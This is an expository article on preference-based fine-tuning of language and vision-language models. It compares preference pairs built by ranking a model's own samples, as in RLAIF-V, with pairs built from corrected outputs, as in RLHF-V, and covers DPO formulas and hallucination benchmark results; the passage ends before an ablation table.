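# Preference data from a model's own ranked samples and from external corrections

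## How preference pairs are made and how a model learns from them

Preference training comes late in the development of a language model, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, after its developers have fine-tuned it on examples of good answers. It uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses to it, a better one called "chosen" and a worse one called "rejected". Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Researchers call the model being trained the "policy", meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

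Developers obtain preference pairs in two main ways. In the first, the policy answers the same prompt several times and a judge decides which answer is better. The judge can be a person, a prompted language model, or a reward model trained on earlier preferences to give each response a numerical score. In the second, a corrector, either a person or a model, rewrites the faulty parts of one of the policy's answers. The rewritten answer becomes the chosen response and the original becomes the rejected one. Both methods have been used in practice. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) notes that Meta used human revisions in developing its Llama 3.1 models.

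Much of the argument over the two sources dates from 2023 to 2025 and concerns vision-language models, which produce text about an image. These models often hallucinate, meaning they state things the image does not support. In *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), human checkers found obvious hallucinations in 45.9% of the answers from GPT-4V, then the most advanced vision-language model.

### Pairs and demonstrations

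The simplest way to teach a model to give good answers is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect good responses and train the model to reproduce them. One practical advantage of preference pairs over this method is that people often find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to write an expert response, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out.

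The other concerns feedback on mistakes, which demonstrations lack. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the text it is given, but its loss has no term that makes a particular mistake less likely. Yu and colleagues attribute much of the hallucination in vision-language models to this gap, because the models had seen plenty of good descriptions but had no feedback marking where a description goes wrong. A rejected response supplies that feedback, and training pushes its probability down. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, call this push a negative gradient. In experiments ranging from toy problems to language models, they found that methods with a negative gradient generally did better than offline methods that only raised the probability of good responses. Supervised methods could still do well enough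 when the model already tended to write the best responses.

Preference training usually follows supervised fine-tuning rather than replacing it. Developers also keep a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model, called the reference model, and measure all later changes against it.

### One description, two pairs

Suppose a photograph shows a wooden table by a window, with two cups and a bowl of oranges on it. The policy is asked to describe the image and writes, "A wooden table stands by a window. On it are three cups and a bowl of oranges." The description is correct except for the number of cups.

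To make a pair by ranking, the developers ask the model the same question again. A language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to its probabilities, so the second answer will usually differ. Here it is "The photo shows a sunny kitchen with two cups and some fruit on a table." A judge compares both answers with the photograph and prefers the second, so it becomes the chosen response and the first becomes the rejected one. The answers differ in the number of cups, but also in their wording and in whether they name the oranges. If the second answer had also said "three cups", the judge would have had to decide on other grounds, or the developers would have had to draw more samples.

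To make a pair by correction, a corrector changes one word of the first answer: "A wooden table stands by a window. On it are two cups and a bowl of oranges." The corrected answer is the chosen response, and the original is again the rejected one. The policy wrote everything in both responses except the changed word.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues put the two procedures into short formulas. With $x$ for the prompt, $\pi$ for the policy, $y_w$ for the chosen ("winning") response and $y_l$ for the rejected ("losing") one, ranking is

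$$y_1, y_2 \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x), \qquad (y_w, y_l) = \text{Judge}(x, y_1, y_2),$$

where the sign $\sim$ means "sampled from", and correction is

$$y_l \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x), \qquad y_w = \text{Corrector}(x, y_l).$$

Among vision-language methods, RLAIF-V follows the first formula and RLHF-V the second. Other recipes exist, and they appear in the literature as points of comparison:

| Kind of pair | Chosen response | Rejected response |
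|---|---|---|
| Ranked own samples | The policy's own text | The policy's own text |
| Corrected samples | The policy's text with a corrector's edits | The policy's own text |
| Ranked samples from other models | Another model's text | Another model's text |
| Stronger model preferred | A stronger model's fresh answer | The policy's own text |
| Injected errors | A trusted reference answer | An answer with deliberately inserted errors |

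### From a preference to a training signal

A judge's verdict is a single bit: this one, not that one. To learn from it, a training method needs an assumption about how verdicts relate to quality. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that each response has a hidden score, or reward. If two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same prompt have the scores $s_1$ and $s_2$, the probability of preferring the first is

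$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}} = \sigma(s_1 - s_2).$$

Here $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two gives 0.88.

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a reward model $r$ to many such verdicts and then trains the policy to earn a high reward without drifting far from where it began:

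$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big].$$

In this formula, $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The KL divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses sampled from the policy, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly this movement is penalized. The penalty matters because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy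 can find strange text that scores well.

Rafailov and colleagues showed that one can reach the same optimum without fitting a separate reward model. The best policy for a given reward has a known form,

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\Big),$$

in which $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. In words, the best policy is the reference model with each response made more or less likely according to its reward. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log(\pi_r(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, but the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization, or DPO:

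$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)\big], \quad r_w = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}, \quad r_l = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

The quantities $r_w$ and $r_l$ are implicit rewards. Each records how much more or less likely a response has become since training began. The gradient of the loss, which tells the optimizer how to change the parameters, is

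$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(-(r_w - r_l)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Training steps go against the gradient, so the second bracket pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. The factor $\sigma(-(r_w - r_l))$ scales this push. At the start, the policy is identical to the reference model, so both ratios equal one, both implicit rewards are zero, and the factor is $\sigma(0) = 0.5$ for every pair, regardless of where the pair came from or how improbable its chosen response is. The factor then shrinks for pairs the policy has learned to order correctly and grows for pairs on which it has moved in the wrong direction. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this factor.

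The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so small changes per token add up quickly. For example, suppose $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, and both responses have 100 tokens. If training makes every token of the chosen response about a tenth more likely and every token of the rejected one about a tenth less likely, then $r_w$ is about 1, $r_l$ is about −1, and the factor drops from 0.5 to 0.12.

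The loss depends only on $r_w - r_l$, so it falls whenever that difference grows, even if both responses become more likely or both become less likely. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues stress that these two cases can produce very different models from the same pairs.

### What "on-policy" means

In reinforcement learning, data are strictly on-policy only if the current policy produced them, so they stop being on-policy once an update changes the policy. Work on language models uses the term more loosely. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) still counts samples from a recent checkpoint, a saved earlier version of the policy, as on-policy. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) call a response on-policy, regardless of its source, if $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) > \epsilon$ for some small threshold $\epsilon$. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026)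 uses the same rule.

The probability-based sense is useful here because it allows a corrected response to be on-policy even though the policy did not write it. It is best treated as a matter of degree. No single cut-off would suit all lengths, since even a 100-token response in which every token had an 80% chance has a total probability of about two in ten billion. It makes more sense to compare a response's probability with that of responses of similar length that the policy does write. In the example of the table, the policy may well have given "two" nearly the same probability as "three", in which case the correction is about as on-policy as the original. If the cups were really egg coddlers, and the policy gave that phrase one chance in a million, the two-word correction would take the whole response far off-policy.

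Models tend to assign higher probability to their own responses than to responses from elsewhere. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) reports a test of this on 2,000 prompts, each with two responses from the policy and two from elsewhere. Every starting model in the study showed this tendency.

A model's own samples become more off-policy as training changes the model. Tajwar and colleagues varied this effect by drawing larger batches, so that the policy had changed before it trained on the last samples, and by taking more training steps on each batch.

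### Who writes, who judges, and when

Any set of preference pairs depends on who writes the responses, who judges them, and whether the developers collect new pairs as the policy changes. These three choices are independent, but the word "online" tends to blur them. A person can judge the policy's samples or another model's. A fixed dataset can consist entirely of samples the policy produced before training. Developers can also keep collecting corrections during training if the corrector works on the policy's new answers.

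*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two mismatches that follow from these decisions. A dataset written by another model fits the policy badly from the first step, while one written by the policy itself fits well at first and worse as training proceeds. In the paper's headline experiment, human raters preferred summaries from an online version of DPO in 63.74% of comparisons and those from the ordinary offline version in 7.69%. But the online version learned from the policy's current samples, judged by a language model, while the offline version learned from an older dataset with human labels. Because all three decisions differed, we can't tell from the result which of them mattered.

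In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of renewing the training answers. The model always wrote its own answers to mathematics problems, and the same automatic checker always marked them. The researchers varied only $s$, the number of training steps between refreshes of the copy of the model that wrote the answers. Training is offline when $s$ is infinite and fully online when $s = 1$. On the Math500 test, the model scored 47.4% before training, 53.7% after offline DPO, 58.9% with a refresh every 100 steps, and 58.7% with a refresh every step. Renewing the answers therefore improved on offline training, and a refresh every 100 steps was enough to get the benefit. If a comparison of ranked samples with corrections renews one set and freezes the other, some of the effect of renewal will be misattributed to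 the source of the data.

### The benchmarks

Four tests recur in this literature, two for descriptions of images and two for text. Object HalBench measures the share of detailed image descriptions that mention objects not in the image, and the share of all object mentions that refer to such objects. *Image Tokens Matter* (2025) describes the common set-up, which uses 300 photographs, eight prompts, and a language model that extracts the objects from each description. *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) checks descriptions of 1,004 annotated images for invented objects and for how many of the real objects they mention. It also includes yes-or-no questions about objects, attributes and relations. Both tests remain in use. *SARGO* (2026) applies Object HalBench to current vision-language models, and *Tell Models Where to Deviate* (2026) applies AMBER.

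The coverage figure is needed because a model can score well by saying less. In the original AMBER results, Qwen-VL hallucinated in 23.6% of its descriptions and GPT-4V in 30.7%, but GPT-4V mentioned 67.1% of the annotated objects and Qwen-VL only 49.4%. Neither benchmark's description score would catch the third cup on the table, since cups are present and only the number is wrong, but AMBER's yes-or-no questions do cover numbers.

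MixEval-Hard measures whether a model answers difficult questions correctly. Ni, Xue and colleagues built it in *MixEval* (2024) by matching real web queries to similar benchmark questions with known answers, and kept 1,000 hard ones. AlpacaEval gives a model general instructions and measures its win rate, which is how often a language-model judge prefers its answers to those of a fixed reference model. In AlpacaEval 2.0, the reference model is GPT-4 Turbo. AlpacaEval has no answer key, and its judge tends to favour long answers. *RainbowPO* (2024) explains that the length-controlled version fits a statistical model of the judge's preferences that includes the difference in length, and uses it to remove the effect of length from the win rate.

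## The case for ranking the model's own samples

DPO reweights what the reference model already writes, so training can make a chosen response common only if that model already gives it some probability. When the policy's own samples are ranked, the chosen response usually has enough. The rejected response also comes from the policy, so lowering its probability suppresses something the model actually writes. Corrected pairs share this second advantage.

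Supporters of ranking also argue that it helps keep the policy from learning irrelevant habits of style. Two sampled answers differ in wording as well as content, as in the example of the table, but the policy wrote both under the same settings, so any phrase is about as likely to appear in a rejected response as in a chosen one. Over thousands of pairs, the differences in wording mostly cancel out, leaving the differences the judge used to choose between answers. If somebody else writes all the chosen responses, the policy can lower its loss by imitating that person's phrasing without learning to count cups. Ranking can still teach style if the judge favors one. For example, if the judge prefers long answers, the chosen responses will tend to be longer.

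Ranked data are also easy to renew. When the policy changes, the developers sample new answers and the judge scores them. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), a study of a model that adjusts sound on request, explains that a fixed dataset can fail because each pair gives DPO information about only two responses, while the probabilities of all other responses shift without supervision. If training pushes the model toward a new kind of bad answer, the old pairs contain no examples of it. Fresh samples do contain examples, and the judge can give those answers low scores.

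### How RLAIF-V builds its pairs

*RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2024) turns this argument into a complete procedure for vision-language models. Its judge is an open model of similar ability to the policy, chosen to avoid needing human labels or a stronger proprietary model.

The procedure starts with an image and an instruction from public datasets, whose images range from everyday photographs to film stills and landmarks. The policy generates several answers with the same prompt and sampling settings. Only the random seed, the number that determines the random draws, changes. The paper calls these samples "deconfounded" because identical conditions keep style from being confused with accuracy.

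Next, a language model splits each answer into atomic claims (single statements of fact), leaving out opinions. The first answer about the table would yield four claims: the table is wooden, it stands by a window, it has three cups on it, and it has a bowl of oranges on it. The model then turns each claim into a yes-or-no question, such as "Are there three cups on the table?" The researchers trained a small Llama 3 model to do both jobs, using 2,000 examples from a larger model.

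The judge receives the image and one question at a time. It doesn't have to write an explanation. The procedure compares the probability that the judge gives to "yes" with the probability it gives to "no", and rejects the claim if "no" is more probable. The score of a response $y$ is minus the number of its rejected claims:

$$S(y) = -n_{\mathrm{rej}}(y).$$

If the judge rejects only the first answer's claim of a third cup, that answer scores −1. If it accepts every claim in the second answer (a sunny kitchen, two cups, some fruit on a table), that answer scores 0 and becomes the chosen response. The researchers also tried scoring answers by the share of claims rejected instead of the number. The model trained that way mentioned nonexistent objects in 27.1% of its Object HalBench responses, compared with 13.3% when the score was based on the number of rejected claims.

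Any two responses with different scores can form a pair, and the researchers keep at most two random pairs per instruction. Counting errors favours short answers because they make fewer claims that could be wrong. To offset this, the researchers discard pairs in which the chosen response is too short, so that chosen and rejected responses differ in length by less than one word on average. The filter does not balance detail, however. An answer that says "fruit" is less likely to be wrong than one of the same length that says "oranges".

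The policy then trains on the pairs with DPO, and the updated policy answers the next set of instructions. RLAIF-V repeats this for four rounds of 4,000 instructions each.

### What RLAIF-V achieved

Yu, Zhang and colleagues applied the procedure to two models. LLaVA-NeXT, with 34 billion parameters, judged the samples from LLaVA 1.5, which has 7 billion. OmniLMM, with 12 billion parameters, judged its own samples.

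| Measure (%) | LLaVA 1.5 before | LLaVA 1.5 after | OmniLMM before | OmniLMM after | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, responses with a nonexistent object | 54.5 | 10.5 | 19.4 | 4.5 | 13.6 |
| Object HalBench, mentions of nonexistent objects | 27.8 | 5.2 | 10.9 | 2.9 | 7.3 |
| Responses with a hallucination, judged by people | 67.1 | 44.5 | 52.7 | 35.6 | 45.9 |
| AMBER, accuracy on yes-or-no questions | 73.5 | 76.8 | 86.5 | 88.0 | 83.4 |

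LLaVA 1.5 ended up with a lower response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench than its own judge, which scored 12.6%, and OmniLMM improved without an outside judge. This is possible because checking a claim is easier than writing a description. A description needs many correct words in a row, while the judge answers one short question at a time. The researchers' test of the judge's accuracy supports splitting the task this way.

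The gains are largest for invented objects. When people looked for hallucinations of every kind, they still found them in 44.5% of the trained LLaVA model's answers. When GPT-4 compared each model's answers with GPT-4V's, it preferred the trained OmniLMM's for trustworthiness in 58.1% of cases but for overall helpfulness in only 28.3%. LLaVA and OmniLMM both improved slightly on MMStar, a benchmark of general ability, so the training doesn't seem to have damaged their other skills.

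At inference time, a trained model can also generate several answers and return the one with the highest average implicit reward per token. The average is used because the total favours short answers. With 16 candidates per question, OmniLMM's hallucination rate in the human evaluation fell further, from 35.6% to 29.5%.

The researchers also used the pairs from OmniLMM's first round to train four other models, including LLaVA 1.5. Hallucinations fell in all four, in some cases by more than in OmniLMM itself, so developers can reuse the data. Because these pairs contained another model's writing, the benefit can't have depended entirely on each policy having written its own samples. The two responses in each pair did still share a style. The result therefore fits the argument from style better than the argument from probability, as does the finding that human-corrected text worked less well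 as the chosen response in the researchers' own test.

### When fresh samples help

How much a model gains from fresh samples depends on how likely it already is to produce good answers. Tajwar and colleagues showed this first in a toy problem, in which a response was a string of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100. A response's reward was the average of its tokens' known rewards, so there were no judging errors. In one version, the reference model seldom used the best tokens. In the other, the best tokens were close to the ones it used most. The policy repeatedly sampled responses and trained on the best of them. For the same total number of samples, small batches from the most recent policy worked better than large batches, which went stale as the policy changed. Stale samples did much less harm when the best tokens were already common.

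The researchers then trained language models on artificial preferences about length, which let them measure success exactly. Fresher samples gave shorter answers and faster learning when the shortest answer was best, but made almost no difference when the best answer had the average length of the existing data. Fresh samples had an even larger advantage in a third experiment, where short answers were best and the preference data had a very different length distribution from the policy's own answers. In a test with AlpacaFarm, a dataset of realistic instructions, and a model of 1.4 billion parameters, fresher samples earned more reward, as in the first experiment.

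Ranking a model's own samples helps most when the model rarely writes the best answers, because training can move it toward them in stages. Suppose its answers average 200 words and shorter ones are better. A batch might include a 170-word answer, which wins its comparison. Training then moves the average toward 170 words, and the next batch may include a 140-word answer that the original model would hardly ever have written. A fixed dataset can't supply new, shorter answers as the model improves. Each stage needs samples that vary in quality, so the process stalls on prompts where every sample fails in the same way.

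Tajwar and colleagues also trained with DPO on fresh samples. The policy answered each prompt several times, and a reward model ranked the answers to form the training pairs. In the experiments where short answers were best, this version converged faster and reached a better result than DPO on fixed pairs. It also did better than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, though the researchers caution that this needn't hold in general. When the best answers were already common, all methods performed about equally.

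The samples don't have to be new at every step. PPO did about as well with eight passes over each batch as with one. A simpler method, which trained only on the best answer to each prompt, improved with a second pass but got worse with too many. Lanchantin and colleagues likewise found that a refresh every 100 steps was enough.

These experiments support replacing stale samples with fresh ones, but they don't test corrections. They also keep the same judge, a reward model trained on the original preference data, so the fresh samples add no new human judgments.

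Pairs that share a style may isolate the error well but still do little to raise the probability of the better answer, which complicates the argument from style. When the 1.4-billion-parameter model was trained with DPO on pairs of similar responses, both the chosen and the rejected response became less probable. The probability went to other responses, which could be good or bad. The chosen responses did become more probable when a larger model was trained on pairs from different models, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Tajwar and colleagues think the greater difference between the responses helped, as did the larger model's capacity.

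### Requiring a chosen response without errors

A ranking only shows that one response is better than another. Under RLAIF-V's scoring, an answer with two false claims beats an answer with four, and training then raises the probability of the better answer despite its false claims. In *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) proposed allowing a response to be chosen only if a classifier finds no hallucination in it.

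Their classifier is Qwen2-VL, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, with an extra layer that outputs the probability of a hallucination. They trained it on 8,400 labelled answers from LLaVA 1.5. To get the labels cheaply, they had DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, compare each answer with a reference answer. To score a new response, the classifier also receives the image, the question and the correct answer.

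For each prompt, the policy generates five responses, and those with a hallucination probability below 0.5 count as clean. The response with the lowest probability becomes the chosen one, and the response with the highest becomes the rejected one. The method excludes prompts for which all five responses are clean or none is. The training loss gives most weight to pairs whose implicit rewards are nearly equal, because the model does not yet clearly favour either response. It gives less weight to pairs the model already orders correctly by a wide margin, and to pairs it orders incorrectly by a wide margin, because these may be mislabelled.

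The researchers ran two rounds of training, and only the second used the policy's own samples as both the chosen and the rejected responses. In the first, the chosen responses were reference answers from existing datasets, partly to make the model write longer responses. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5, the share of responses with hallucinations on Object HalBench fell from 55.0% to 48.7% in the first round and to 12.3% in the second. For the 13-billion-parameter version, it fell from 52.0% to 11.3% over both rounds. The larger model's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions about images, fell from 52% to 25%, slightly below GPT-4V's 28%.

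In the same evaluation, the 7-billion-parameter RLAIF-V model scored 14.7% on Object HalBench, so the stricter rule had a small advantage. The model trained with the stricter rule also had a lower hallucination rate on AMBER, 13.6% against 16.2%. But its descriptions covered 48.6% of the annotated objects, compared with 50.4% for RLAIF-V and 51.6% for the untrained model, so some of the improvement may come from describing a little less.

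The researchers then changed parts of the second round, with the special weighting switched off throughout:

| Second-round data | Object HalBench response rate (%) | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Own samples, with the classifier's filter | 13.7 | 34 |
| Own samples, without the filter | 19.0 | 65 |
| Reference answers as chosen responses | 24.3 | 48 |

Removing the filter gave worse results, even though it nearly doubled the amount of data. On MMHal-Bench, the model did slightly worse than the original LLaVA 1.5, at 61%. A clean chosen response evidently matters even when both responses come from the policy.

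The last row is weaker evidence for using the policy's own text than it looks. Reference answers from a dataset differ from the policy's samples in style, length and probability all at once, and the experiment doesn't identify which difference caused the worse result. An edited version of the policy's own answer would differ much less. The method also depends on outside knowledge, since the classifier is given the correct answer to every question, but that knowledge only affects which of the policy's samples is preferred.

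### Which samples to pair

When developers have several scored samples per prompt, they usually take the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, often out of five. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested whether this rule works better with more samples. They sampled between 5 and 200 responses per prompt from four models, two based on Llama 3 and two on Mistral 7B, and scored them with a reward model. Taking more samples did not steadily improve the trained models, and in some cases made them worse.

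To find out why, they looked at the spread of scores for each prompt, which roughly followed a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. They picked seven responses: the highest, the lowest, and the ones closest to $\mu$, $\mu \pm \sigma$ and $\mu \pm 2\sigma$. Seven responses give 21 pairs, so they built 21 datasets for each of the four models and trained 84 policies. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 when the chosen response is always the highest-scoring one and only the rejected response changes.

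| Starting model | Lowest rejected | $\mu - 2\sigma$ rejected | $\mu$ rejected | $\mu + 2\sigma$ rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned by the researchers | 16.8 | 19.1 | 17.8 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 43.1 | 48.1 | 47.7 | 25.9 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned by the researchers | 15.9 | 19.6 | 17.3 | 8.0 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 33.5 | 34.2 | 28.9 | 19.8 |

Rejecting a response two standard deviations below the mean worked best for all four models. If the rejected response is nearly as good as the chosen one, the model has little to learn from, and the training loss hardly falls. Rejecting the lowest-scoring response reduces the loss most, but the model performs worse, which the researchers take as a sign of overfitting. When the rejected response was average, Llama 3 8B Instruct did almost as well as it did with the best setting, but Mistral 7B Instruct lost more than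 five points.

A pair isn't necessarily useful just because the policy wrote both responses. That was true of all these pairs, yet the win rate for Llama 3 8B Instruct varied from about 25% to 48% depending on how the responses were paired.

Xiao and colleagues turned the result into a rule of choosing the best of all the samples and rejecting the worst of a random five. They use the worst of five to approximate $\mu - 2\sigma$. For a normal distribution it lies only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean on average, but that is enough to avoid the extreme low end. With this rule, results mostly improved as the number of samples grew to 200, though the gains shrank. At 400 samples per prompt, Llama 3 8B Instruct reached 49.1%, compared with 42.0% when the worst of all the samples was rejected. An earlier paper had reported 48.2% with only five samples, so the extra sampling added little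 on this measure.

Cleverer ways of selecting pairs may not add much either. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared selection strategies for online DPO with the same prompts and labelling budget, and found that random selection was hard to improve on.

### Ranked samples and online reinforcement learning in 2026

Systems from 2026 still rank their own samples, though often during training instead of beforehand. For many tasks, developers now use reinforcement learning that doesn't need pairs. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to one prompt, scores each, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. As Lanchantin and colleagues explain, GRPO requires answers from the current policy, whereas DPO can also learn from older answers.

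GRPO and online DPO both train a policy on its own samples, as evaluated by a judge. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) uses a single reward model either to pick the highest- and lowest-scoring responses for DPO or to supply scores directly to GRPO. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) also uses one judge for both repeated rounds of DPO and online reinforcement learning. According to the analysis in *Ultra-DPO* (2026), online DPO in effect pursues the same objective as reinforcement learning from human feedback. It also shares the weakness that a biased reward model mislabels fresh samples just as it would old ones.

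Several comparisons favour online training over fixed pairs, though few isolate the reason. In *WildReward* (2026), DPO on samples collected beforehand barely improved Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while online DPO with the same reward model improved it clearly, but the online version also drew eight samples per prompt instead of four. In the audio study, the model trained with DPO on fixed pairs did not reliably produce the required output format when $\beta$ was low, while the model trained with GRPO always did, even with $\beta$ at zero. *Align2Speak* (2025) compared the two algorithms on a text-to-speech model. The character error rate was 2.68% before training, 0.89% after DPO and 0.56% after GRPO. With a sampling technique that already made the speech clearer, the two rates were almost the same, at 0.55% and 0.53%, although GRPO still matched the target speaker's voice better.

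*Humanline* (2025) reports a consensus in recent work that online training can give better results, but that it takes more computation and time and is less stable. Some researchers therefore try to improve training on fixed data. The method in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) narrows the gap between the two approaches, but repeated rounds of fresh data can still give better results on some tasks.

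*Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes open models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters from the French company Mistral. In the online DPO used to train them, the current policy writes two answers to each prompt, and a reward model estimates the probability that each is the better one. The loss uses these probabilities instead of simply labeling one answer the winner, so pairs of similar quality have less influence than pairs with a clear difference. Any answer that gets stuck in endless repetition automatically loses. Fresh samples help here because the repetition is the model's own fault and appears when it generates text. Liu and colleagues report that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than supervised fine-tuning or DPO on fixed data.

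The reasoning versions of Ministral 3 are first trained with GRPO, initially on mathematics, code and visual problems and then on general requests, where a language model grades the answers against a checklist. Online DPO comes last, to improve conversation. It substantially raised the two larger models' scores on chat benchmarks. The smallest model showed no significant gain on public benchmarks but did better in Mistral's own human evaluations.

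*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar order for a Swiss family of open models, with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers first and DPO afterwards. The 8-billion-parameter model trains on online pairs, while the 70-billion-parameter model uses a mixture of online and fixed pairs. Both families now use reinforcement learning for much of their problem-solving training and still use preference pairs for qualities that are harder to check.

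Fixed pairs are also still used when each attempt takes a lot of resources. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains an agent to carry out research tasks, for which online reinforcement learning is resource-intensive. Before preference training starts, the agent attempts each task several times and a language model scores the attempts. Pairing each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst gives four pairs per task and about 21,000 in all.

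## The case for correcting what the model wrote

Ranking can only choose among answers that the policy has already written. If the policy wrongly writes "three cups" every time it describes a photograph of a table, a judge can still prefer one description to another, but no pair will contain the right number. A person who edits a description can add the right number. Supporters of correction argue that an edit, unlike a ranking, teaches the model where the mistake is and what should replace it.

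Yu and colleagues argued for correcting the model's answers in 2023, when they introduced RLHF-V. They found that annotators often couldn't agree on how to rank long answers, because each had its own merits and flaws. For example, one description of a table might miscount the cups but name the oranges, while another counts them correctly but mentions only "some fruit". Even when annotators agree, the model still has to learn which of the many differences between the two answers led to the preference.

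The researchers describe the difference between a chosen and a rejected response as a sum of three parts:

$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n.$$

$Y_p$ is the behavior people prefer, such as counting correctly. $Y_s$ is shallow bias, meaning features that correlate with chosen responses but don't affect people's judgment, such as a favorite word. $Y_n$ is linguistic noise, the many ways of saying the same thing. Noise doesn't bias the model, but it hides the useful signal, so the model needs more data. When an edit changes only the mistake, nearly all of the difference between the original and edited responses is $Y_p$.

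Yu and colleagues did not measure these three parts, but the formula helps show where the two camps differ. Supporters of ranking point out that sampling both responses from the same policy also limits shallow bias, but the noise remains and has to average out over many pairs. On this account, the main advantage of correction should be that it needs fewer pairs, and ranking might catch up given enough data.

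### How RLHF-V uses corrections

Muffin, a vision-language model built on a language model with 13 billion parameters, answered 1,400 prompts, and human annotators rewrote the parts of its answers that the images didn't support. The edited answers averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Objects accounted for 41.2% of the corrections, positions for 20.3% and numbers for 16.5%. The rest concerned attributes, actions and other details.

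Ordinary DPO gives every token in a response the same weight, while RLHF-V gives more weight to those in corrected segments. If $y_u$ is the set of unchanged tokens and $y_c$ the set of corrected ones, the score of a response is

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{y_i \in y_u} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{y_i \in y_c} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\Big], \qquad N = |y_u| + \gamma\,|y_c|.$$

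Here $y_{<i}$ is the text before token $i$, and $N$ keeps long responses from having an advantage. The researchers set $\gamma$ to 5. The corrected description of the table has 17 words, and only the word "two" is new. If each word were one token, "two" would carry about 6% of the weight in an evenly weighted average and 24% in this one.

Plain DPO's training signal is already somewhat concentrated on the correction. The original and corrected responses are identical up to the first edit, so the log-probabilities of that text cancel when the loss subtracts one implicit reward from the other. Text they share after the edit cancels only partly, because the model predicts it from different preceding text in each response.

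RLHF-V also includes two changes unrelated to preferences. The researchers fine-tuned the model on VQAv2, a dataset of short questions about images with human answers. They also stopped cropping training images at random, since a crop can remove an object that the accompanying text mentions.

### What the corrections achieved

The paper's main result is that 1,400 corrected answers cut the hallucination rate by 34.8%. That figure is the relative fall in answers with invented or misidentified objects, from 33.6% to 21.9%, on a test in which people checked answers to 146 prompts. The share of answers with a hallucination of any kind fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, a relative fall of about 26%.

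The researchers also tested versions of the model without some of the components, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the corrections from that of the question-answering data:

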